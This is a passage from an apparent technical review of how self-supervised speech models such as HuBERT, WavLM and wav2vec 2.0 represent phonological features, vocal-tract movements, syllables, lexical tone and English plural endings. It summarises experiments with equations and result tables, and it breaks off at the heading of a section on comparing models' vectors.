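The vector arithmetic that Gauthier and colleagues applied to word endings also works on single sounds. [d] differs from [t] only in voicing, as [b] does from [p]. If a model represents voicing separately from the rest of a sound, the step from [t] to [d] should also lead from [p] to [b]. The structure that models share with linguistics might then lie in features, below the level of the phoneme. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested this equation:

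$$\mathbf{r}_{[b]}\approx\mathbf{r}_{[d]}-\mathbf{r}_{[t]}+\mathbf{r}_{[p]}$$

where **r** is a model's vector for a phone, averaged over the frames of that phone.

### Adding and subtracting phones

The phones and their features come from PanPhon, a table that describes more than 5,000 phones with 21 features. Each feature is present (+), absent (−) or not applicable (0). For the four phones in the equation, part of the table looks like this:

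| | Voiced | Made with the lips | Made with the front of the tongue | Nasal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [b] | + | + | − | − |
| [p] | − | + | − | − |
| [d] | + | − | + | − |
| [t] | − | − | + | − |

Subtracting the row for [t] from the row for [d] leaves only voicing. Adding that to the row for [p] gives the row for [b]. A program searched for every set of four phones that works out in this way, so that

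$$\mathbf{h}_1-\mathbf{h}_2=\mathbf{h}_3-\mathbf{h}_4$$

where **h** is a phone's row in the table. The two phones in a pair may differ in several features at once. Each set gives two analogies, because [b] is also to [d] as [p] is to [t], and in that case the place of articulation changes.

TIMIT's English sentences gave 236 sets from 43 phones. VoxAngeles, a collection of words from 95 other languages, gave 468 sets. Only 57 of its 567 phones were common enough to use, so the test covers many languages but few rare sounds.

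Two recordings of [b] never have identical vectors, so the equation can only hold approximately. Choi and colleagues measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between vectors and required

$$\overline{\cos}(b,\ \text{not }b)\;<\;\overline{\cos}(b,\ d-t+p)\;<\;\overline{\cos}(b,\ b')$$

The upper baseline is the average similarity between two different recordings of [b]. The lower baseline is the average similarity between a [b] and a random different phone. The program picks a random [d], [t] and [p], combines their vectors, and compares the result with a random [b]. It repeats this 1,000 times and averages the similarities. If the upper baseline were 0.7 and the lower 0.2, to use invented numbers, an average of 0.5 would count as a success and 0.15 as a failure. A success also requires that the 99% confidence intervals of the three averages not overlap.

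The success rate is the share of sets that pass. All three models are the large versions, trained only on English, and the table gives each one's best layer.

| Vectors from | English | 95 other languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

WavLM does as well on other languages as on English, although 68% of the sets from those languages contain a phone that English lacks. HuBERT's rate falls by half on those languages. WavLM learned from spontaneous as well as read speech and was trained to ignore added noise, but Choi and colleagues could not isolate the cause of the difference. Wav2vec 2.0's score is low partly because of the measure. The vectors in the model's later layers all point in nearly the same direction, so the two baselines are close together.

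The acoustic features do much better when they are computed on each phone cut out separately rather than on the whole recording. MFCCs then reach 67% on English and 50% on the other languages, beating wav2vec 2.0 on both and HuBERT only on the other languages. Choi and colleagues suspect that normalising the loudness of each phone separately causes the improvement. Much of the additive structure is therefore already in the sound, so a model does not have to discover all of it.

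The criterion is also fairly lenient. Even [p] alone would probably pass as an approximation of [b], since it is more like [b] than the average phone is. A stricter test checks whether [b] minus [p] is more similar to [d] minus [t] than to the difference between two mismatched phones. The models still outperform the acoustic features on this test, though they do best in their middle layers, and the test could use only 36 of the English sets and 112 of the others.

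The voicing steps are similar but not identical. Choi and colleagues also computed a general vector for each feature by subtracting averages, as they did in their study of neighbouring phones. A vector computed from a single pair of phones typically has a cosine of only about 0.5 with the general vector for the same feature. That is an angle of about 60 degrees, whereas unrelated directions would be close to 90 degrees apart.

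The test also doesn't establish that the models use the particular features in PanPhon. If the table replaced "high" and "back" with their sum and their difference, the program would find the same sets of four phones and the same success rates. The results support the claim that properties of sounds add up in these models, but they don't show which list of properties is right.

### Scaling a feature

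Choi and colleagues then changed the size of the step:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{r}}_t=\mathbf{r}_t+\lambda\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here **v** is the general vector for a feature, and λ sets how much of it to add. When λ is 1, a sound's vector moves by the average difference between sounds with the feature and sounds without it. The researchers took 3,000 recordings, chose one phone in each, and added **v** to every frame of that phone in WavLM's last layer, with a random λ between −5 and 5. A vocoder, a network trained to turn such vectors back into sound, then produced the altered recordings.

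Choi and colleagues repeated this for eight features and measured an acoustic property associated with each. For example, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract falls as the tongue rises, so adding "high" to a vowel should lower that resonance. All eight measurements moved in the expected direction, in English and in the other languages. The match for nasality is hard to interpret, because they list a narrowing of the lowest resonance as the expected result but explain in an appendix that nasal sounds have a broader one.

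The changes were gradual. Subtracting more voicing from a [b] made the vocal folds start vibrating later after the lips opened. Adding more made them start earlier, eventually while the lips were still closed. Adding nasality to [b] weakened its burst and introduced a low murmur, as in [m]. Adding rounding to the vowel [i] lowered its resonances, as rounding the lips does, although English has no such rounded vowel. The same procedure with MFCCs had almost no consistent effect, which suggests that WavLM's directions are more usable than the MFCC success rates alone would imply.

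The rounding vector also depends on the speech used to compute it. The vector computed from English mainly changes the second and third resonances, while the one computed from other languages mainly changes the first and second. These changes are in line with how rounded and unrounded vowels differ in each collection. The vector seems to summarise what rounding sounds like in a sample of speech rather than an abstract property that is the same everywhere.

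### Graded features and discrete categories

Phonology usually treats a feature as either present or absent, so /b/ is voiced and /p/ is not. *On Structured Sparsity of Phonological Posteriors for Linguistic Parsing* (2016) distinguishes these discrete, "canonical" features from "surface" features, which vary continuously in the speech signal. The vectors behave like surface features, in that [p] changes gradually into [b] along the voicing scale.

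This does not rule out categories, because Choi and colleagues constructed the intermediate vectors themselves, and real speech might never produce them. The vectors of real sounds could still form two tight groups with empty space in between. Testing this requires giving a model intermediate sounds and checking where their vectors fall.

Psychologists test people for categorical perception by playing them a series of sounds that changes in even steps from one category to another, such as from /ba/ to /da/ (*Categorical Perception*, 2020). Listeners' reports of what they hear change abruptly within a narrow range of the series, and they tell neighbouring sounds apart best near that boundary.

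*Sylber* (2024) adapts the test to speech models. It uses 52 pairs of words that differ in one consonant, such as "ball" and "mall" or "down" and "town". For each pair, a synthesiser controlled by lip and tongue positions produced 51 steps from one word to the other. A model scores near 0 if its vectors jump from one word to the other at the boundary, and 0.25 if they change evenly with the sound.

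| Vectors from | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Mel spectrogram | 0.196 |
| wav2vec 2.0, base | 0.174 |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 0.143 |
| HuBERT, base | 0.141 |
| HuBERT, large | 0.170 |
| WavLM, large | 0.140 |
| Sylber | 0.112 |

Most of the standard models are roughly halfway between the two extremes. They sharpen the boundary compared with the spectrogram but do not divide the series into two categories. Size has no consistent effect, since the larger wav2vec 2.0 is more categorical than the smaller one, but the larger HuBERT is less categorical than the smaller one. Sylber, which learns to give all the frames in a syllable-sized stretch a similar vector, comes closest to two categories, although its training does not directly reward them. All the words came from one synthetic voice, so the scores may not carry over to ordinary speech.

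Speakers with dysarthria provide evidence from natural recordings. *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable* (Muller et al., 2026) measures how far apart HuBERT places consonants that differ in a feature, relative to the spread within each group. Among 890 speakers of five languages, the separation shrank as the disorder became more severe, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.55. This is consistent with HuBERT representing features on a graded scale, but the average separation would also shrink if a speaker sometimes produced a clear [b] and sometimes a clear [p] for the same word.

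If features are graded, a clustering program has to divide a scale that has no obvious gaps. K-means might split voicing into four ranges, none of which has to end at the English boundary between /b/ and /p/. This is another reason, besides context, why a phoneme receives many learned units. Languages also divide the scale differently, with three phonemes in Thai (/b/, /p/ and /pʰ/) and two in English. The same voicing direction could be used for both languages, but it would not determine how many phonemes each has along it.

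### Features of sound and features of distribution

PanPhon's features describe how a sound is made, but linguists can also group sounds by where they occur in words. [ŋ] sounds like [g], which has the same place of articulation, and like [m], which is also nasal. Its distribution is closer to that of [ʒ], the last sound of "beige", because both tend to come at the ends of English words. Choi and colleagues tested only sound-based features, so their success rates cannot show which kind of similarity a model's representations reflect more.

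Breiss and Gauthier (2025), in *Do speech models use phonological features?*, compared the two. They used canonical correlation analysis, which searches for a weighted combination of the model's dimensions and a weighted combination of features that vary together as closely as possible:

$$\max_{\mathbf{w},\mathbf{u}}\ \mathrm{corr}(X\mathbf{w},\,Y\mathbf{u})$$

Each row of *X* is a model's vector for a sound, and the same row of *Y* lists that sound's features. The sounds were 39 English phonemes in syllables of one consonant and one vowel, in either order, spoken by ten synthetic voices. One version of *Y* had 17 features based on sound, and the other had 34 based on how the phonemes are distributed in words. The models were wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, and a HuBERT trained on ambient noises instead of speech.

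The two kinds of features produced similar correlations but different errors on new data. The study's poster, *Speech models' phoneme representations are more phonetic than distributional*, describes the models' representations as primarily sound-based, which is a firmer claim than the one in the published abstract. Its main example is [ŋ] and [ʒ]. Even after being fitted to the distributional features, the model's vectors did not capture the similarity between these two sounds.

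The small difference in correlation is weak evidence that the models encode distribution. With 34 features for 39 phonemes, a weighted combination can pick out almost any group of phonemes, so some combination is likely to correlate well with whatever the model represents. The errors on new data are more informative because the analysis wasn't fitted to that data. Still, isolated syllables provide little of the context in which a model might represent distribution, and the poster's results come from a single layer.

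Abdullah and colleagues found a similar pattern in learned units. When they arranged phones in a tree by how similar their units were, the first split reflected a difference in sound between obstruents, such as [b] and [s], which block or restrict the airflow, and sonorants, such as [m] and vowels.

A model organised mainly by sound could have excellent features and still not connect the stop in "speak" with the one in "peak".

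### Movements of the vocal tract

Sound-based features have a physical origin, because each one corresponds roughly to a movement the speaker makes. If models recover those movements, articulation could be the common cause of the features found in different models and languages.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Evidence of Vocal Tract Articulation in Self-Supervised Learning of Speech*, using recordings from eight English speakers who had small sensors attached to the lips, the lower front teeth and three points on the tongue. The sensors recorded up-down and front-back positions, giving twelve numbers at each moment. For each speaker, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts these numbers from a model's vector for the same frame.

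With WavLM, the predicted and actual positions had an average correlation of 0.81. With the larger HuBERT, five minutes of sensor data per speaker were enough to reach a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.80 using all the data. Accuracy also rose and fell across the layers much as it does for phonemes.

*Self-Supervised Models of Speech Infer Universal Articulatory Kinematics* (Cho, Mohamed and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to 62 speakers of English, Mandarin and Italian. It compared models trained on English, Mandarin, Korean, French or Dutch, and two multilingual models. Every group of models averaged above 0.8, while the acoustic features averaged 0.66. A model trained on over 1,000 languages did no better than one trained on English.

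They also predicted one speaker's movements with a formula fitted to another speaker, after a linear adjustment between the two. When the two speakers shared a language and dialect, their predictions usually correlated at about 0.85 or higher. The adjustment worked as well between men and women as within either group, but less well between dialects. The training language also mattered slightly. Models trained on English beat those trained on Mandarin by 0.019 for native English speakers, but not for English speakers from China. Cho and colleagues conclude that the models infer the movements that cause the sound, along with some habits of particular languages.

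Articulation also looks like the kind of compact summary the natural abstraction hypothesis calls for. *Coding Speech through Vocal Tract Kinematics* (Cho, Wu et al., 2024) presents a system that reduces a recording to the movements of the lips, jaw and tongue and a description of the voice source. The system produces intelligible speech from these, even for speakers who weren't in its training data.

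But a model can encode articulation without inferring causes. Articulatory movements shape the sound, so any detailed encoding of the sound will contain information about them. In *Acoustic-to-articulatory Inversion of the Complete Vocal Tract from RT-MRI*, Azzouz, Vuissoz and Laprie (2026) used magnetic resonance imaging to film one French speaker's vocal tract for 3.5 hours, then trained a network to predict the outlines of eight parts of the tract from sound. The average error was 1.49 millimetres with HuBERT's vectors, 1.51 with MFCCs, and lowest, at 1.48, with acoustic coefficients that do not use the mel scale.

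HuBERT therefore added almost no information about overall shape, though it was somewhat better for the tongue and for the narrow gaps that most affect the sound. The network of Azzouz and colleagues could combine acoustic features over time, whereas the linear formula of Cho and colleagues used one frame at a time. So some of the difference between 0.66 and 0.8 may come from the context that a transformer adds to each frame. The models mainly put the information in a form from which a simple formula can estimate the movements, for many speakers and languages.

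The sensors also don't track the larynx, which produces voicing, or the velum, the flap that lets air into the nose for [m] and [n] (*Interpretable Modeling of Articulatory Temporal Dynamics from real-time MRI for Phoneme Recognition*, 2025). Voicing and nasality are two of the main features. In the magnetic resonance images, HuBERT had no advantage over MFCCs for the velum, with errors of 1.35 and 1.34 millimetres. The images, taken 50 times per second, are too infrequent to show the vocal folds vibrating.

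The prediction errors suggest that what can be recovered depends more on sound than on movement. In 29 of the 100 worst frames, Azzouz and colleagues found that the predicted position was right for the part of the vocal tract essential to the sound but wrong for the rest. For /p/, for example, the lips have to close, but the tongue can already move toward the next vowel, and the silence during the closure does not reveal its position.

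Articulation remains a good explanation for why features carry over between languages, since people everywhere have similar vocal tracts. The acoustic regularities those tracts produce would explain it about as well, and these experiments can't separate the two. Neither explanation extends to phonemes, which vary from language to language.

### From features back to phones

If a phone is a sum of features, it should be possible to recognise it from those features, even without an example of that phone. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) builds a working method on this idea. It uses TIMIT's labels to estimate a direction for each PanPhon feature, then measures how strongly each frame of a new recording points in each direction. This gives a map of activations over time, like a spectrogram with features in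 place of frequencies.

To find boundaries, the method looks for moments when the activations **m** change abruptly:

$$\delta(t)=1-\cos(\mathbf{m}_{t-1},\,\mathbf{m}_t)$$

It combines this with six other signals, including a comparison of spectrograms and three that use the separate directions for the previous phone. To name the phone between two boundaries, it finds the phone in PanPhon whose features best fit the activations in the middle frame.

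Bharadwaj and colleagues compared this with two versions of WavLM that they trained fully on the same labels, one on the phone in each frame and the other on sequences of phones without timing. Boundary scores are R-values, where 100 is perfect. The recognition error is a phone error rate that penalizes a mistake less when the two phones share more features.

| Method | Boundaries, English | Boundaries, 95 languages | Recognition error, English | Recognition error, 95 languages |
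| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on frames | 89.6 | 63.0 | 8.7 | 40.2 |
| Trained on sequences | 70.6 | 49.2 | 7.2 | 22.4 |
| Feature directions | 80.0 | 75.1 | 22.9 | 24.3 |

The feature directions do much worse than the trained networks at recognising English phones. In other languages, they find phone boundaries best, and their recognition error is close to that of the network trained on sequences, with 47,000 trainable parameters compared with the network's 316 million. They seem to transfer better because training on English labels makes a network learn patterns specific to English.

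Most of the recognition errors come from misplaced boundaries. With the correct boundaries, the error falls to 11.1 on English and 8.4 on the 95 languages. In those languages, the error is 6.4 for phones that also occur in TIMIT and 9.4 for phones that don't. The method had no labelled examples of the second group, so it could identify them only by their combination of features. This is stronger evidence than the analogies provide that features combine in the same way across sounds, because the method has to choose one phone from the whole table.

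The boundaries are hardest to find where features change slowly. In English, the method misses 57% of the boundaries between two vowels or between a vowel and a sound such as [w]. It also splits 20% of stops in two, perhaps at the release.

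## Syllables, tone and word structure

A learner could also divide speech at the edges of syllables or words, and either division gives a complete record of what someone said. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (Kamper, 2026) measured how compact such records are. Kamper grouped the phones of 960 hours of transcribed English audiobooks into syllables, words or common phrases. A language model then predicted each unit from the ones before it, and the better it predicted a unit, the fewer bits that unit needed.

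With a perfect language model, the choice of unit would not affect the bitrate. If "York" always followed "New", for example, sending it would take no extra bits. Real models have limited capacity, so the choice can matter. With a transformer of 20 million parameters, the bitrate was lowest for words, at 28.07 bits per second, compared with 29.56 for phones and 29.27 for a vocabulary with 5,000 added phrases. The bitrate for words is only 5% lower than for phones, and words require an output list of about 56,000 items instead of 39. Efficiency alone therefore gives a learner little reason to prefer one level over another.

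### SD-HuBERT: syllables from a task about whole utterances

Cho, Mohamed and colleagues (2023), in *SD-HuBERT*, took the standard HuBERT and trained it further on a task that concerns a whole clip of speech. An extra vector collects information from all the frames of a five-second clip, and from it the network computes probabilities over a list of categories that nobody has defined in advance. A student and a teacher network, related as in SpidR, receive the same clip with different frames hidden and different parts stretched in time. Training makes their answers agree by minimising

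$$-\sum_k P_{\text{teacher}}(k\mid x_1)\,\log P_{\text{student}}(k\mid x_2)$$

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two altered clips and *k* is a category.

Although this formula doesn't refer to syllables, after training, frames from the same syllable have similar vectors in the ninth layer. In the eleventh layer, many frames near syllable edges have vectors of almost zero length, and a program cuts the recording at these near-zero vectors. Some of the pieces still contain two or three syllables, so a minimum-cut algorithm divides them further so that frames are similar within each piece and different between pieces.

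The usual boundary score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of proposed boundaries that are correct) and recall (the share of true boundaries found). With a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, SD-HuBERT scored 67% on English audiobooks and HuBERT scored 35%.

Cho and colleagues suggest that predicting hidden frames forces HuBERT to track fast movements of the vocal tract, and that without this task the network can discard them. The later layers of SD-HuBERT do contain less articulatory information. *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* (Komatsu, Kawakita and colleagues, 2026) found that the category SD-HuBERT chooses removes 61% of the uncertainty about who is speaking. The added task therefore seems to reward recognising voices more than words, and the syllables may be what remains in the middle layers once finer detail has gone.

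### Sylber and SyllableLM: training on a model's own segments

Two later systems train a network to make its segments more uniform. Each frame's vector has to match the average vector of the segment that contains it:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t-\bar{u}_{g(t)}\rVert^2$$

Here *s* is the student's vector for frame *t*, *g*(*t*) is the segment containing that frame, and *ū* is the teacher's average for the segment. The systems differ in where the first segments come from.

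Sylber takes its first segments from SD-HuBERT, trains on them, and then trains again on segments from the new network. Afterwards the vectors are so uniform within a segment that a simple program can find the boundaries. The program described in *Sylber* moves through the recording, adds each frame to the current segment if it is similar enough, and treats vectors with very small magnitude as silence.

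Baade, Peng and Harwath (2024), in *SyllableLM*, derive the first segments from the prediction errors of an unmodified HuBERT. They hide one second of speech, record how well HuBERT predicts each hidden frame, then shift the gap and repeat. A syllable's frames are hard to predict when the whole syllable is hidden, and easier once its beginning or end is audible. A minimum-cut program groups frames whose predictions improve together. Baade and colleagues then apply the training formula above twice, either to HuBERT or to data2vec 2.0, another self-supervised model. To find boundaries with the trained model, they choose the cuts that minimise the distance between frames and their segment's average.

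Researchers compare segments with human syllables by averaging the vectors within each segment and clustering the averages. They then compute the two purities as they do for phones, but with syllables instead of phones and segments instead of frames. Komatsu and colleagues tested several systems on the same recordings, including their own SylReg, which learns to produce similar vectors for a recording and a copy of it with an altered voice.

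| Model | Clusters | Boundary F1 (%) | R-value (%) | Syllable purity (%) | Cluster purity (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuBERT | 4,096 | 58.7 | 39.1 | 61.8 | 33.9 |
| SD-HuBERT | 4,096 | 67.5 | 70.7 | 54.1 | 46.2 |
| Sylber | 4,096 | 72.2 | 75.9 | 64.0 | 43.9 |
| SylReg | 4,096 | 72.2 | 54.1 | 70.5 | 42.5 |
| SyllableLM | 8,192 | 74.4 | 62.4 | 76.6 | 33.9 |
| SylReg, distilled into data2vec 2.0 | 8,192 | 74.7 | 63.1 | 79.5 | 34.9 |

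The purities in the last two rows are not comparable with the others because those rows use more clusters. SyllableLM's R-value is lower than Sylber's because SyllableLM divides the speech into too many segments, 5.9 per second, when the speakers produced 4.4 syllables per second.

HuBERT scores much higher here than in the 2023 test, where its F1 was 35% and its syllable purity 28%. The network is the same, but Komatsu and colleagues used the eighth layer instead of the ninth and allowed far more cuts, which raised recall from 27% to 76%. HuBERT's syllable purity also exceeds SD-HuBERT's, so the earlier comparison understated how well the base model represents syllables.

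### Whether the base objective is enough

The strongest evidence that predicting missing speech is enough for a model to learn syllables comes from *ZeroSyl* (Visser, Malan and colleagues, 2026). *ZeroSyl* uses the larger version of WavLM without any further training, so the syllables can't be attributed to an added task. It computes the length of each frame's vector in the thirteenth layer, smooths these lengths over three frames, and places a syllable boundary at each prominent peak.

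This simple method reached an F1 of 72% and an R-value of 75%, compared with 69% and 71% for Sylber and 75% and 77% for the best version of SyllableLM on the same test. ZeroSyl's clusters were also the purest of the three, at 80%, though it uses WavLM Large, a bigger network than the other two systems use. LossPred, Baade and colleagues' prediction-error method, is further evidence. It reached an F1 of 60% on HuBERT without extra training, compared with 47% for a method based on the similarity of HuBERT's vectors.

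So the base objective produces information about syllable boundaries, and the added training makes it easier to extract. But the researchers found it with the help of human syllable labels. Visser and colleagues chose the layer, smoothing and peak height based on how well each setting scored on labelled recordings. Komatsu and colleagues stopped training SylReg after 10,000 steps because the match with syllables worsened soon afterwards. Without labels, they would not have known which layer to examine or when to stop.

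The syllables could also come fairly directly from the sound. Vowels are usually louder than the consonants around them, so loudness tends to rise and fall once per syllable. *findsylls* (2026), a toolkit for dividing speech into syllables, cites methods going back to Mermelstein's *Automatic segmentation of speech into syllabic units* (1975), which used dips in loudness. Visser and colleagues did not compare ZeroSyl with a method of this kind. Sylber's results in other languages fit the acoustic explanation. It was trained only on English audiobooks, but its F1 is about 72% on English conversation, Spanish and Mandarin alike. It is therefore probably responding to something that syllables share across languages, not to the rules of English.

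### The number of cuts selects the level

The researcher also decides how many segments the program makes. Baade and colleagues varied this number and compared the boundaries with phones, syllables and words:

| Boundary F1 (%) for | 4.3 segments per second | 5.0 per second | 6.25 per second | 8.33 per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phones | 54.3 | 58.7 | 65.2 | 72.0 |
| Syllables | 73.2 | 73.0 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
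| Words | 74.0 | 71.8 | 66.0 | 56.8 |

At 4.3 segments per second, close to the true rate of syllables, the boundaries match words slightly better than syllables. The two are hard to separate in English because most syllables begin a word. Kamper counted 13.0 million syllables and 9.4 million words in the LibriSpeech training recordings, which puts the share at about 72%. A program that found exactly the syllable boundaries would still score about 84% for words, and one that found exactly the word boundaries would score the same for syllables. A language with longer words would be a better test.

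The scores for phones need even more caution, because a tolerance of 50 milliseconds on either side covers more than the length of a typical phone, so a badly placed boundary can still count as correct. Even syllable boundaries are only roughly in the right place. SyllableLM's F1 falls from 73% to 45% when the tolerance is reduced to 20 milliseconds.

### Tone and the language of training

Syllables resemble one another across languages, so finding them is weak evidence that a model has learned a particular language's contrasts. Lexical tone is a better test. Speakers of every language vary their pitch, but in Mandarin the pitch pattern of "ma" determines whether it means mother, hemp, horse or scold. English speakers use pitch for things such as emphasis and questions, but not to distinguish words in this way. A model that learned each language's contrasts would form tone categories from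 Mandarin recordings but not from English ones.

In *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language* (2024), Shen, Watkins and colleagues compared models trained on English and French with models trained on Mandarin, Vietnamese and Cantonese. They averaged each model's vectors over each Mandarin syllable and trained a linear probe to predict the syllable's tone. The test syllables contained strings of phonemes absent from the probe's training data, so the probe could not succeed by memorizing which tone usually goes with "ma".

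Probes trained on any layer of any model identified tones more accurately than probes trained on pitch curves or MFCCs. The models trained on tone languages did better overall, and the accuracy of the English and French models dropped sharply in their last layers. Training on one tone language did not always help with another. On Vietnamese, the Mandarin model did about as well as the English one, perhaps because Vietnamese tones also depend on voice quality.

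de la Fuente and Jurafsky (2024), in *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models*, also found that models represent tone or word stress better if their training language has it. They trace the advantage to the transformer layers, which add context, and not to the representation of the local sound. Tone needs context because the pitch moves over the whole syllable. When Kirby and colleagues trained probes to tell Mandarin's third tone from its fourth, accuracy rose from 82% in the convolutional layers to 99% in the higher transformer layers.

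The effect of the training language is small, however. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (Gubian, Krehan and colleagues, 2025) examined wav2vec 2.0 models trained on four languages. In all of them, phones, tones and speakers occupied largely separate directions. Probes for phones and tones did only modestly better when the training language matched the test language, mainly in the later layers. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) found that the order in which models learn properties depends on how far those properties are from the raw sound, so pitch seems to follow the same course in training as other properties.

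Training on transcripts has a clearer effect. Shen and colleagues found that further training to transcribe speech improved the Mandarin model's representation of tone and worsened the English model's. English spelling does not use lexical tone, while choosing the right Chinese character often requires it. Models trained only on recordings therefore seem to represent pitch in detail, with a slight bias towards the language of those recordings, and information about words then determines how much of that detail they keep.

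Mandarin tones also have a kind of allophone. When two third tones occur in a row, speakers pronounce the first with a rising pitch, like the second tone. Shen and colleagues' labels record the dictionary tone, so a model that represented the spoken pitch would score lower on these syllables.

### What clustering does to tone

In *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, Osakuade and King (2026) tested how much of this information survives in learned units. They used one HuBERT model trained on Mandarin and another trained on African languages including Yorùbá, whose three tones are mainly level pitches. Probes identified the vowel and its tone from either the original vectors or the centroids that replaced them. The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect.

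| Input to the probe | Mandarin vowel | Mandarin tone | Yorùbá vowel | Yorùbá tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original vectors | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| K-means, 500 units | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Neural quantiser, four lists of 125 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| K-means in two rounds, 50 + 450 units | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

K-means preserves the vowels almost perfectly but loses much of the tone. According to Osakuade and King, this is because changing the vowel moves a vector much further than changing the tone does, so k-means uses most of its clusters for vowels and consonants. Increasing the number of clusters from 1,000 to 5,000 raises the Mandarin tone score only from 0.80 to 0.87.

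The two-round method supports this explanation. It first sorts whole phones into 50 clusters, subtracts each phone's centroid from its vectors, and then clusters what is left. The subtraction reduces the large differences between phones, so the second round captures more of the tone. But the method requires the start and end of each phone, which Osakuade and King took from transcripts.

Mandarin loses more than Yorùbá, which the paper attributes to Mandarin's contour tones. The difference could also come from the recordings, because the Mandarin ones come from 400 people and the Yorùbá ones from a single speaker. A pitch that is high for one person can be low for another, so tone is harder to cluster across many voices.

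The size of the loss also depends on how the probe receives the units. In *Do Discrete Self-Supervised Representations of Speech Capture Tone Distinctions?* (Osakuade and King, 2024), the probes received 200 units as labels, without the centroids' positions. With English-trained HuBERT, the tone score fell from 0.71 to 0.45 in Mandarin and from 0.86 to 0.49 in Yorùbá. But the score for Yorùbá vowels fell by about as much, from 0.96 to 0.57. Only the later experiment, which keeps the positions, shows a loss specific to tone in Yorùbá.

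K-means, which can separate variants of one phoneme, thus also tends to merge tones that distinguish words.

### Regular English endings

Word endings add another level, at which one unit of grammar can have several pronunciations. The ending of English plurals and of verbs such as "runs" is [z] after most voiced sounds, [s] after most voiceless ones, and [ɪz] after hissing sounds like the one in "cheese". Gauthier and colleagues also tested how far wav2vec 2.0 and their word-trained probe distinguish different sources of this ending. They did this with their word arithmetic, for example by adding the difference between "exist" and "exists" to another word.

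The tests used 753 nouns and 52 verbs that belong clearly to one category. Each score is the average rank of the correct word among all the recorded words, and random guessing would give about 94,000. Wav2vec 2.0 separates real endings from accidental ones. Its average rank was 6.7 for real plurals and 76 for pairs like "though" and "those", which only resemble a singular and a plural. The probe's average ranks were 1 and 8.4. Switching between nouns and verbs worsened the average rank by 35 places in wav2vec 2.0 and by 7 in the probe.

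The probe might have lost the difference between [s] and [z]. To check, Gauthier and colleagues applied the step that turns "lip" into "lips" to "bay" and measured whether the result was closer to "bays", the regular plural, or to "base", which copying the [s] of "lips" would produce. The result was closer to the regular form in the overwhelming majority of cases, and every time for most of the 35 sets of words.

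The probe's output therefore matches the part of the linguist's rule that fits the ending to the preceding sound, but it depends little on whether the ending has a grammatical function. This pattern is more abstract than similarity between final sounds, but it need not come from a stored rule. English has thousands of pairs like "bay" and "bays", and the probe could have learned a typical difference from them. A recording of an invented word such as "wug" would be a better test, because "wugs" could not have been in the network's training data.

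The main tests also used the same 100 hours of speech that had trained the probe. The overall pattern recurred in about five hours of new speech, but that sample had too few words to repeat the detailed comparisons reliably. Using word labels, the probe learned a linear formula that extracted the regularity from wav2vec 2.0's vectors, but the vectors themselves still reflected the other differences between the endings.

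### Matching human categories and finding them in the signal

Syllable clusters come closer to matching syllables one-to-one than phoneme units do to matching phonemes. The test recordings contain 4,973 different syllables, so 4,096 clusters is roughly the right number for a one-to-one match. In Sylber, the most common cluster for a syllable covers 44% of that syllable's occurrences. The corresponding figure for phonemes was 9% with 500 units, but having so many units per phoneme made a high figure very unlikely.

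Syllable systems do better partly because they divide the recording into segments first and then give each segment one label. This prevents the spurious label changes within a segment that cause most errors in the phoneme systems. A fair comparison would segment the speech into phones before clustering.

Boundaries that match human syllables more closely can make worse units. Komatsu and colleagues made their program merge neighbouring segments more readily, which raised the R-value from 63% to 76%, but the merged segments lost details that distinguish words. When the units were turned back into speech, the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong rose from 5.5% to 14.5%. A language model trained on the coarser units also became worse at telling real words from invented ones.

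*Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level* (2026) describes a system that learns to transcribe from recordings and unrelated text by matching patterns between the two. When the system had no tool for converting spelling into sounds, syllables gave better results than letters or words. This does not show that syllables work better than phonemes, because English letters are a poor substitute for phonemes.

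Visser and colleagues compared language models trained on ZeroSyl's syllables with models trained on SpidR's much shorter units, and found that the more useful unit depended on the task. SpidR's units were better for telling real words from invented ones, such as "manufacturer" from "manifelturer". ZeroSyl's were better for recognising grammatical sentences when the models were trained on 6,000 or 60,000 hours of speech, and their advantage grew with more data.

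## Whether differently trained models agree with one another

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that learners agree with each other, but two models can both match phonemes without agreeing. Suppose one model splits every phoneme into units according to the sound before it, and another according to the sound after it. Both have a PNMI of 1, but once the phoneme is known, a unit from one model gives almost no information about the unit from the other. Conversely, two models that both grouped the stop in "speak" with /b/ would match phonemes less well but could still agree completely.

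A high PNMI does guarantee some agreement. If *U* and *V* are the units of two models and *P* is the phone, then

$$\frac{I(U;V)}{H(P)}\;\ge\;\mathrm{PNMI}_U+\mathrm{PNMI}_V-1$$

because two sets of units that together seem to give more information about the phone than there is must overlap. HuBERT's 500 units have a PNMI of about 0.67 on English. For two models at that level, the right-hand side is 0.34. Forty phonemes carry at most 5.3 bits, so the guaranteed overlap is at most 1.8 bits, while 500 units can carry almost 9. Agreement between models therefore needs its own measurements.

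### Comparing vectors directly

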